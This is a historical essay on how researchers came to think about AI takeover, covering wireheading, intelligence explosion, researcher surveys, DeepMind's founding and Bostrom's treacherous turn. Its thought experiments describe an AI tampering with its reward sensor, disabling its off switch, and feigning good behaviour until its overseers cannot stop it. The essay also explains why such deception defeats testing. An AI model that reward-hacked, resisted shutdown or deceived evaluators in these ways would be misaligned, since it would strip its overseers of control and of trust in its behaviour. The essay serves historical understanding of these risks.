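Suppose that a robot cleans an office and that a sensor gives it up to 100 points a day. Honest work earns it 80, because some stains never come out. It could instead spend one day rewiring the sensor, earn nothing that day, and receive 100 points every day afterwards. Over three days, honest work earns 240 points and rewiring earns 200, so a robot that plans only three days ahead keeps cleaning. Over 30 days, rewiring is better. The possible results for a robot that plans 30 days ahead are:

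| What the robot does | Expected points in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Cleans the office | 2,400 |
| Rewires the sensor, and nobody interferes | 2,900 |
| Rewires the sensor, with a 20% chance each later day that someone switches it off for good | About 400 |
| Rewires the sensor and spends a second day disabling its off switch | 2,800 |

The third row shows why supervision works on a weak machine. The robot does best by behaving as long as people are likely to catch it misbehaving and it cannot stop them. In the fourth row, the robot can disable the switch before anyone notices, so supervision gives it a reason to resist people. The fault that at first only left the office dirty now endangers the owner. Yudkowsky warned in his chapter against any design that relied on programmers controlling a "reward button", because a smarter machine could take the button from them.

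A program had already done something like this. In the early 1980s the American researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for usefulness. One rule raised its score by adding its name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries. Lenat responded by preventing the rules from changing part of the program. This was enough for Eurisko, which did not understand what he was doing.

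Omohundro, however, expected most advanced machines to protect the systems that measure their success, which seems to be the opposite prediction. The two predictions apply to machines with different goals. A machine whose goal is to earn points succeeds by rewiring the sensor. But if its goal is a clean office and the points are only a measurement, rewiring the sensor would leave the office dirty and the machine unable to tell. In the same way, a parent who wants her children to be safe would refuse a pill that only made her believe they were.

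Designers could therefore avoid wireheading by giving a machine a goal about the world. But they could often specify "a clean office" only through a sensor, or "a happy person" only through examples. A machine that learned from such a signal might end up pursuing either what the signal was meant to measure or the signal itself. As with the tanks, its behaviour would look the same in both cases until it could tamper with the signal.

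### Why ability might jump

All these dangers would be easier to manage if machines improved slowly, because people could correct an early mistake while they were still in control. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely. Good had given the basic reason, which was that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain why the jump might come without much warning.

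In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite until the reaction could sustain itself. Whether it could depended on k, the average number of further atomic splits each split caused. If k is 0.9994, one split leads to a total of about 1,700 before the reaction dies out, but if k is 1.0006, the reaction doubles roughly every 1,200 rounds and never dies out by itself. The physicists added layers steadily, and the 57th raised k above 1.

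If each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads to slightly more than one further improvement, its abilities could grow rapidly, like a nuclear chain reaction, even after decades of slow research. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to judge the speed of a future AI by the speed of AI research, just as it would be a mistake to judge the speed of a nuclear reaction by the speed of physics research.

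The comparison shows that a gradual change can have a sudden effect, but it leaves out that nobody could calculate k for AI as Fermi could for his reactor. The number for AI might also fall as the easy improvements ran out.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolution had worked steadily on both, yet only humans built cities. An AI project with a promising demonstration might attract $100 million and buy a thousand times as much computing power, although he doubted that this would make the machine a thousand times as intelligent. People might also misjudge how close a machine was to human intelligence, because the gap between a dull person and Einstein seems enormous to them but is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human. A machine that had seemed stupid for years might therefore pass through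 the whole human range quickly.

Yudkowsky also argued that nothing in physics prevented a mind from running a million times as fast as a human brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He imagined it designing proteins, ordering them from laboratories and using them to make the first nanomachines within about a week. He warned that every added detail makes a story less probable, and offered this as only one possible path. The one-week timeline is hard to believe, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. The machine could run only a few trials in that time, so it would have to get almost everything right from theory.

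Hanson, the economist from the extropians list, doubted that one project could leap so far ahead of the rest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their arguments from 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which competitors would copy, buy and sell, so that the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky thought the most important insights might be few and stay inside one machine. Economic history mostly supported Hanson's view, but no past invention had been able to do research.

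### Strategies for everyone, for most people or for a few

The speed of the jump also affected who had to act. Yudkowsky sorted proposals for reducing the risk by how much cooperation they needed:

| Kind of strategy | Who must cooperate | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Everyone, since one defector can ruin it | Nobody ever defects |
| Majoritarian | Most of a large group, such as voters or legislators | The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and many Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones |
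| Local | One group with enough talent, determination and money | The group can solve the problem before anyone builds a dangerous AI |

He thought unanimous strategies were hopeless, including attempts to give up a technology, such as Joy's. Majoritarian strategies, which would include Hibbard's public movement, sometimes succeed but take decades. Local strategies were usually the most practical, he argued, because raising $100 million is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

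Yudkowsky favoured a local strategy, which was to make sure that the first AI able to improve itself rapidly was Friendly. It could then prevent dangerous AIs from appearing, or protect people in some other way. If rapid self-improvement never happened, the work would still be useful, just as a bridge strong enough for trucks will also carry cars. A plan that relied on slow progress would fail completely if progress was fast.

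He expected little from controls on supercomputers, because laptops would eventually match their power and even watches and dishwashers already contained computers. Better hardware worried him because it would help people build an AI by brute force without understanding it, but would not help them make it Friendly.

The local strategy has a serious weakness because every group can believe it is the careful one. If the world's safety depends on who finishes first, each group has a reason to hurry, and Armstrong and colleagues later found that precautions suffer in this situation. The strategy also requires everyone else to trust a few people nobody elected. Yudkowsky would have replied that it was a response to the facts. He wrote that if a single defector can destroy the world, no human decision can change that.

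### Goertzel's choice between a Buddha and a Big Brother

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI, compared the dangers of AI with those of a world without it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), he expected AGI, nanotechnology and engineered organisms to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself or the laws of physics prevented them. He saw two strong options. One was to build an "AI Buddha", which would repeatedly improve itself and might transform the universe, at some risk to the human race. The other was to build an "AI Big Brother", a dictator designed for stability that would keep the peace and stop people from creating dangerous technologies.

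Big Brother would deal with both misuse and national competition, because no terrorist or government could act against it. It would also end human progress, perhaps forever, and its builders would still have to give it the right goal. Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha, but he wanted to experiment with primitive AGIs before anyone chose between them.

He tried to specify what the Buddha should value. A machine that only maximised happiness might replace all life with one endless wave of pleasure, which he called the "universal orgasm" problem. He therefore added growth, meaning more numerous and more complex patterns in the universe. He conceded that humans would probably still not survive under these two values, because other minds could be far happier. So he added choice, which required the machine to let conscious beings decide their own future.

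Choice was only one of three values to balance, however. When two beings wanted different things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall. Between a superintelligence and a human, that would nearly always be the superintelligence. His essay is a good example of what Yudkowsky called philosophical failure, though Goertzel was honest enough to point out the problem with each of his first two proposals himself.

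Goertzel thought that experiments with simple systems would reveal the risks, but Yudkowsky feared that a design could pass every such experiment and then fail when the machine became more capable. Experiments are more useful if ability grows slowly, because researchers then have many chances to see a problem while it is still small.

### Would such a machine be wise enough to be good?

Many people who accepted that superintelligence was possible thought it would also be morally wise. Yudkowsky had once believed something similar. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled thinking that the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost", even after he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone.

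The belief has some support. Bostrom agreed that if moral questions have correct answers that reasoning can find, a superintelligence should find them better than people do. Goertzel suggested that some ethical principles might be "universal attractors", patterns that tend to appear in many complex systems, though he allowed that these might contradict one another.

But a machine that knows what is right will do it only if it also wants to. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral knowledge motivates by itself. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act, while Immanuel Kant thought that any fully rational being would recognise a duty to be moral. If Kant was right and a superintelligence is rational in his sense, the paperclip machine might stop. Some clever people are cruel, which suggests that intelligence alone does not make someone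 moral, although a defender of Kant could answer that such people are not fully rational.

The optimists also had the harder claim to prove, because they had to show that every superintelligence people were likely to build would become good, while the worry was justified if some would not. Bostrom therefore thought the choice of a machine's first goal still mattered enormously, even though the machine might understand ethics better than its makers.

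### Was it too early to worry?

A more common objection was that such machines were too far off to deserve attention. Bostrom replied that there was no good reason to assume superintelligence had a negligible chance of arriving within the lifetime of people then alive, and that even a small chance mattered because the consequences would be so large.

Yudkowsky argued that safety would take years of work and that people could not count on a warning. Nobody could invent Friendly AI at the last minute and add it to a finished design. He was particularly worried about the methods researchers were already improving. Nobody could tell how neural networks reached their decisions, and their inventors had not been thinking about long-term safety. He feared the field would end up with powerful methods that could produce a dangerous AI but could not produce a Friendly one without starting over and doing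 decades of work.

This is a strong reason to start early, but it doesn't tell anyone what to work on. In 2006 nobody knew what a powerful AI would look like. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that rewrote its own program and proved mathematically, at each step, that its goal would stay the same. If AI took another form, much of the detailed work on such proofs might be useless, though the general warnings about goals would still apply. People who thought AGI was a century away could reasonably answer that their successors would know far more about the machines. They would have been wrong to wait only if AGI was much closer than they thought, or if the problem took longer to solve than the time remaining.

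## 2006 to 2011: what researchers believed about these dangers

It is hard to know how many researchers thought AGI was far away, or how many feared it. No survey between 2006 and 2011 seems to have asked a representative group of AI researchers about misuse, national competition and AI acting on its own. The evidence is a handful of conference polls, one official panel, and what a few people wrote at the time or remembered later.

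### The Dartmouth poll

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a three-day conference marking fifty years since the summer project there that gave the field its name. Participants answered an informal seven-question poll, which included the question "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never", so at most 18% expected it by 2056.

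The question set a very high standard, since a machine could plan a war or design a virus without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Someone who doubted that machines could be conscious might also have answered "never" for that reason alone. It is also unclear who took part. Nobody seems to have recorded the number of respondents, and Muehlhauser thought many of them were probably college students. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the respondents as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers.

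Five veterans of the 1956 project attended, and they disagreed too. John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then. Ray Solomonoff, who was still working on machines that learn, thought really smart machines were not far off.

The poll question was about dates, but Solomonoff also spoke about dangers. According to The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), he said he often thought about a dark side of technology that could make weapons easier to produce. At the conference he called the danger political, because computing gives individuals and governments a great deal of power that they can misuse. He hoped people would manage this. Solomonoff, a founder of the field, expected capable machines fairly soon and worried about what people would do with them, much as Joy had.

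### The Oxford survey of catastrophic risks

Two years later, a survey at Oxford did cover danger. People at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their answers, and the table shows the medians for six of the eight causes on the form.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
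|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents ranked AI as the second least likely cause of a million deaths, ahead of only a nanotechnology accident, but tied it with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. They apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people could probably kill everyone, whereas a war or an epidemic would usually leave survivors. They put the overall chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%.

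The ranking of extinction risks is close to the one Bostrom had proposed in 2002, when he put the misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. The similarity is only weak confirmation, since many people at the conference had probably read his work.

The survey's categories also don't cleanly separate the three worries. "Total killed by superintelligent AI" could include deaths caused by a machine pursuing its own goal or by one obeying a tyrant. Deaths in a war between countries racing to build AI could count under wars, AI or both. The survey therefore shows that the respondents took AI seriously as a cause of extinction, but not which of the three worries they had in mind.

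Their advice to governments was just as divided. Some wanted governments to avoid funding emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others wanted crash programmes so that the technologies would be in the right hands and people would understand the risks. If several governments ran crash programmes, each trusting only itself with the technologies, they would start the kind of race that Gubrud had feared.

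Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, though some people may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero. If 40 of 100 participants had left the AI question blank for that reason, the true median would be roughly the tenth-lowest of the 60 answers given, which could be far below 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned that people making such guesses tend to give a danger more weight when a form splits it into named parts, and to overrate whatever comes to mind easily.

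### AGI-09 and the owner of the first AGI

In March 2009, people who were trying to build AGI met in Washington for the AGI-09 conference. Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 of them. Eleven were at universities, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for companies or independent research groups. One was a patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research.

This group expected AGI much sooner than the Dartmouth group did. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. One respondent pointed out that such a machine would have to hide its mental superiority to pass as human. On that view, it might already be well beyond people in other ways.

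Respondents then estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome for each of three possible makers of the first machine to pass the test: an open-source project, the US military and a private company seeking profit. Four of the 21 put it above 60% whoever the maker was. Only four gave the same figure for all three makers. The other 17 thought the maker affected the risk but disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

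Most respondents evidently thought it mattered who built the AGI. Some may have feared what a general or an executive would do with an obedient machine, while others may have thought that one kind of organisation would be more careful than another about setting the machine's goals. The comments support both readings. Several respondents were more concerned about the AGI itself, and others were more concerned that the people in control would misuse it.

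The phrase "negative-to-humanity" was open to interpretation. One respondent predicted that AGI would eliminate nearly all of today's decently paying jobs, while another imagined societies using it to give everyone a long and pleasant retirement. Two people who expected the same technology could therefore give opposite answers, and an estimate above 60% was not necessarily an estimate of the chance of extinction.

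The survey produced some indirect evidence about national competition, although it included no question about whether governments would race. Respondents were asked to imagine that AGI research received $100 billion a year, though a typing error gave some of them the figure of $1 billion. This changed their forecasts by only a few years. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few able people, and several recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded effort that had failed. Goertzel and colleagues thought these answers were probably sincere, since the respondents would have gained from the money. If the respondents were right, a government could not take the lead simply by spending more, and a rich country would have less to gain from a crash programme than Feigenbaum had suggested in the 1980s.

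### How far such small polls can be trusted

With only 21 respondents, the AGI-09 figures would be very uncertain even if those people had been a random sample of AGI researchers. Four of them gave answers above 60%, which would then be compatible with anywhere from about 8% to 40% of all AGI researchers giving such an answer.

The larger problem is that the respondents were not a random sample. People go to a conference on AGI because they think AGI is possible, and to one on catastrophes because they take catastrophes seriously. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If a fifth of the worried researchers attend a conference on the subject, but only one in fifty of the others do, the audience will be 10 worried people and 19 others. A poll of everyone in the room would find that about a third were worried, when the true figure is 5%.

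A larger poll would have the same fault. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence and got 888 responses, most of which named a date within the next 50 years. According to AI Impacts, the respondents were "friends" of some unspecified kind. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled another conference audience and found a median date of 2050 for an even chance of human-level AI. According to the announcement, a small, self-selected group did not prove anything in particular.

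Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later reviewed the early surveys and found that in most of them the participants were mostly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by an objective rule. The gap between the Dartmouth and AGI-09 polls fits this criticism. A large majority at Dartmouth expected to wait more than fifty years, or forever, while the median at AGI-09 was about thirty years. The polls asked different questions, but it seems unlikely that the wording alone explains so large a gap.

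The polls are more useful for comparing one group's estimates of different risks. Participants at the Oxford conference thought superintelligent AI was more likely than an engineered disease to cause extinction, and any general tendency to expect catastrophe should have raised both estimates. The comparison could still be biased, because some participants may have come because of AI in particular, but it is better evidence than the 5% figure.

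### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the field's main scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with the computer scientist Bart Selman as co-chair. The 25 members were much more central to the field than the people at AGI-09. They included Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the Stanford summit, and Andrew Ng, who would later lead AI research at large companies. None of the main writers on AI takeover, such as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, was a member.

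The panel's remit covered human-level AI and beyond. According to AAAI, the panel was to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines, including Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity. It was also to consider whether guidelines or policies could reduce these concerns. Members discussed the issues by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of altering genes.

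Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the panel's findings in an August interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on more immediate practical problems. But they wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and study how likely its different forms were.

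These recommendations do not fit together well, because if the idea still needed a clear definition, the panel was in a poor position to reassure people that it would not happen. The interim report refers to a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but does not set it out, so readers could not tell whether the members had found a flaw in Good's argument or simply thought the machines too distant to matter. Their scepticism is still good evidence of what leading researchers believed, but weaker evidence that they were right.

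The panel was more concerned about misuse. Its members knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had exploited advanced AI, but they could easily imagine viruses and other malware that learned. Such a program might study a person over a long period, drawing on many sources of information, and then act secretly. The panel recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any such crime occurred. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled this as a warning about "criminal AI" that states as well as private groups might build.

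Another group of members considered legal and ethical questions, such as who would be liable when a system that chose medical treatments or military targets did something harmful and unforeseen. They also discussed machines that appear to care about people but feel nothing.

The panel saw no emergency. In 1975 the biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, because the ability to alter genes was new and developing quickly. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and that AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. Horvitz thought the subject should be studied on a more permanent basis, and in 2014 Stanford accepted his proposal for a study of AI's effects that would report every five years for a century. Even then, he expected that delays in using beneficial AI would do more harm than the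 dangers some people feared.

### Shane Legg, from student to forecaster

Shane Legg, the New Zealander who had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence", is the best-documented case of a young researcher who took the danger seriously. In 2006, while a doctoral student in Switzerland, he argued on his blog against the hope that anyone could prove a powerful AI to be friendly.

His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics. It studies ideal agents that learn to do as well as possible in environments they know nothing about. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, devised the best known of these, AIXI. Nobody could build these agents, because the theory assumes unlimited computing power, but researchers could prove things about them.

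Legg used the theory to define intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

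The formula doesn't depend on what the reward is for, so an agent can have a very high score whether or not its goals are good for people. Bostrom's paperclip machine illustrates the same separation of ability from motive. The thesis ends by discussing the implications of superintelligent machines and whether they deserve more study. Legg thought such a machine would have "something approaching absolute power", a phrase that *Superintelligence FAQ* later quoted. He also thought that careful preparation might avert a disaster.

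He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to prepare. In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he gave two objections to solving the problem of Friendly AI before building anything. People who had no particular design in mind would probably miss something important. The solution would also take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that waited for it would probably lose to one that did not. Another reader answered that there was no point in arriving faster unless the plan led somewhere good. Both points are sound, so a careful group is likely to be beaten by one that may not know how to make its machine safe.

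Legg made his own proposal in a 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes. He thought the Singularity Institute was relying on a single approach, a provably correct design under central control, and would almost certainly fail. He preferred an organisation that would work like an investor, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. This would avoid depending on one theory, but it would also reward visible progress, and progress towards a capable machine is much easier to see than progress towards a safe one.

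Legg's forecasts were unusually early. On Halloween 2009, he gave a talk to about 50 people in London. According to Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, his last slide set out what he called the "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Six weeks later, in December, Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI between about 2025 and 2028 and was 90% confident it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

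In 2011 Legg answered questions from Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts about the risks from AI. When Kruel asked whether these risks outweighed others such as nanotechnology, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second, though he said he knew little about disease. He was much less sure how large the risk was. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

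He differed from the usual story of an intelligence explosion on two points. He expected that the people who had built a human-level machine, rather than the machine itself, would first scale it up to well beyond human ability. He thought the machine would probably improve itself after that, but that the speed was unknown and diminishing returns might even make rapid improvement impossible.

Legg also thought awareness of the risk from AI was too low, but he feared that when it rose, large companies or governments might start to "secretly panic" and begin an arms race. Researchers who wanted to warn the world therefore had a reason to be careful about how they did it.

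### What others remember

Most people who now lead AI research left no such record, and later recollections are a poor substitute. Memories change over twenty years, especially when the person being remembered has become famous and friends know what happened later.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was an undergraduate until 2006. His sister Daniela, another co-founder, told Bloomberg Businessweek in 2025 that she remembered him first getting interested in AI at college, after he read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. She recalled interest, not fear, and did not say whether the book's confident forecast or its chapter on dangers impressed him more.

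The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* summarised further memories of Amodei that the *New York Times* has since reported. A friend, Colin Heckman, recalled Amodei telling him in 2007 that the Singularity would arrive by 2040 and that people would gradually become the new superintelligence, or a hybrid of human and AI. A high school classmate said that Amodei had been "obsessed" with building AI correctly to prevent the end of the world. If the classmate's memory is accurate, Amodei worried about AI that people built badly, but the summary gives no date for this worry. As a doctoral student at Princeton, he also read *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of an intelligence explosion.

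### Why takeover stayed a minority concern

These dangers probably received little attention mainly because human-level AI seemed far off. If it was more than fifty years away, as most people in the Dartmouth poll believed, later researchers would have to deal with it. Legg told Kruel that the biggest obstacle was cultural, not financial. He expected the study of AGI's risks to remain on the fringe until researchers believed that human-level AI might arrive within their own lifetimes.

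AI's reputation also discouraged researchers from discussing these dangers. The field had been embarrassed by decades of broken promises, and anyone who warned that machines might take over first had to make a similar claim, that machines would soon be very capable. Journalists still remembered the promises. In *It's a no-brainer*, Bradbury marked the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006 by asking where the robot butlers were. The source of the warnings also counted against them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel's members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". That was a reason to examine the warnings sceptically, but it had no bearing on whether they were true.

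Even a sympathetic researcher had nothing to test. Omohundro's drives were predictions about machines that could reason about their own survival, and no such machine existed. Legg's ideal agents needed infinite computing power. Real machines could not yet make sense of what they saw, and Selman later described Stanley, the car that won the desert race, as having driven around "blind". Computer scientists usually settle disagreements by building something and measuring it, but they could argue about takeover only by analogy and thought experiment, which many of them distrusted.

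Misuse was easier to address than an AI takeover because criminals already wrote viruses and stole data. The AAAI panel could recommend work on detecting intruders that would be useful even if AI made little progress. Nobody could point to a small, existing example of an AI takeover, apart from curiosities such as Eurisko.

There were very few jobs in research on AI's dangers. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) observed in *How long until human-level AI?* that even research on building human-level AI made up only a fraction of the field's work. Research on its dangers was far smaller. The Singularity Institute had a handful of research fellows, and the prize it gave Shane Legg for his work was worth 10,000 Canadian dollars. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked him after his thesis about his goals for the next decade. Legg said he would like to make a significant contribution to AI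 safety but did not expect much, because the problem was so tricky. He thought he might well end up working in finance.

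## 2010 to 2017: how AI takeover became a common concern

In 2010 Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, and Hassabis's friend Mustafa Suleyman. The company set out to build AGI, an aim most researchers still avoided mentioning. By 2017, people who had read the warnings of the 2000s held senior posts at two of the world's leading AI laboratories, and well-known researchers were discussing AI takeover in public.

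### DeepMind and its first investor

Hassabis first used the name DeepMind in public in August 2010, at a Singularity Summit in San Francisco. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million.

Thiel and Legg ranked the dangers differently. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Thiel had said in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Yet both men could support a company that tried to build AGI early. Legg had argued in 2008 that a group that waited for a complete theory of safety would probably lose to one that did not. Someone who believed this had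 reason to join the leading group.

### Results that made AGI seem closer

The most influential result of the period came from the University of Toronto in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to identify objects in photographs, with a thousand categories to choose from and five guesses for each picture. Their network missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. Neural networks were an old idea, but the team made theirs much larger than usual and trained it on more than a million labelled pictures, using chips designed for video games. Researchers call the approach deep learning, because such networks have many layers.

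DeepMind combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In 2013 the company presented a program that learned to play Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. The researchers kept the same design but retrained the program for each game, and it beat an expert human player at three of seven games. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Hodson writes that experts had expected this to take another decade.

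These results weakened the objection that powerful machines were too far off to matter, though they had no bearing on what goals such a machine would have. In 2005 the chess computer Hydra could only play chess, whereas DeepMind's design could learn several games that had little in common. The results also showed which kind of machine to worry about. The field was now adopting powerful methods whose decisions nobody could explain, as Yudkowsky had feared. The machines people were building looked less and less like the one he had hoped for, which would prove that each change to itself was safe.

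AI's successes also drew people into the field. Dario Amodei studied the brain for his doctorate in physics. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that by the time he finished, AI was working in a way it had not when he started, so he decided to build parts of an intelligence himself.

### The terms of Google's purchase

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computers but also wanted to limit what Google could do with the technology. Journalists and former staff have since reported two main terms of the deal.

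One promise concerned military use. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying the agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". In 2024, TIME described the promise as covering military work and surveillance.

The other concerned AGI. In 2019 Hodson reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. One of his anonymous sources said this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner, and another said all three founders sat on the board.

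These terms show that, at the time of the sale, the founders feared misuse by armies and control by a single company. The terms left the problem of giving a machine safe goals to DeepMind's own researchers. Bostrom was impressed and told The Guardian that he could not think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism when a large company bought it. He also defended the secrecy around the board, saying that its work concerned long-term issues and should be done well rather than quickly.

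The secrecy made it impossible for outsiders to check whether the board did anything. According to TIME, it met only once, and Google soon replaced it with general AI principles that did not forbid sales to armies. Google removed the principles' ban on weapons in 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026, despite an open letter of objection from more than 600 employees, reported by Fortune (2026). Turner, who resigned over the contract, concludes that society needs binding contracts and independent auditors because it cannot rely on well-meaning people to stand firm. He is not neutral, since he took part in the dispute, but the board's single meeting is strong evidence for his view.

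### The step that *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a best-seller. Much of it brought together the previous decade's arguments about goals, drives and an intelligence explosion. Bostrom warned that the first machine to improve itself quickly might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world.

Bostrom's main addition was an argument that it might not be enough to keep a new machine in a closed environment and release it only after it had behaved well for a long time. Suppose the machine has a goal its makers would dislike and understands its own situation. If it misbehaves while it is weak, they will correct it or switch it off. It does better by cooperating until nobody can stop it and only then pursuing its goal, a shift Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

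The network in Yudkowsky's tank story passed its test by accident, but Bostrom's machine would pass on purpose, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose developers think a new machine is as likely to have a harmful goal as a harmless one, and their test exposes 90% of the harmful ones. A machine that passes then has about a 9% chance of being harmful. But if every harmful machine recognises the test and behaves harmlessly during it, the chance remains 50% after a pass.

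The treacherous turn requires a machine that has a goal extending beyond the test, knows that people are testing it, and can hide its intentions without a slip. Machines would probably acquire these abilities gradually, so developers might see clumsy attempts at deception before any succeeded, which would be a valuable warning. But if developers trained away each attempt they noticed, they might be left with a machine whose deception went unnoticed. No machine in 2014 came close to meeting the conditions, so the treacherous turn was as hard to study by experiment as Omohundro's drives had been.

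Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence reached people the mailing lists had not. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many researchers disagreed. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison assumes that people will have plenty of time to solve the problem once it is near, which Bostrom doubted.

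### The 2015 meeting and open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico between writers on AI risk and leading AI researchers. It then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including Hassabis, Legg, Hinton and Musk. So did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, whose panel had suggested in 2009 that scientists reassure the public about loss of control.

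The letter was easy to sign because it praised the benefits of AI, called for machines that do what people want, and did not mention extinction or takeover. A longer accompanying document discussed jobs, law and weapons as well as the control of very capable machines. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone feared a takeover, but it shows that a senior researcher could now support AI safety work without embarrassment.

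The money probably mattered more. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, a hundred times what Thiel gave the Singularity Institute in 2006, and that summer the institute awarded grants to 37 projects. The meeting also helped with the cultural obstacle, which Legg had thought was the main one, because academics could now apply for a grant in the subject as they would in any other.

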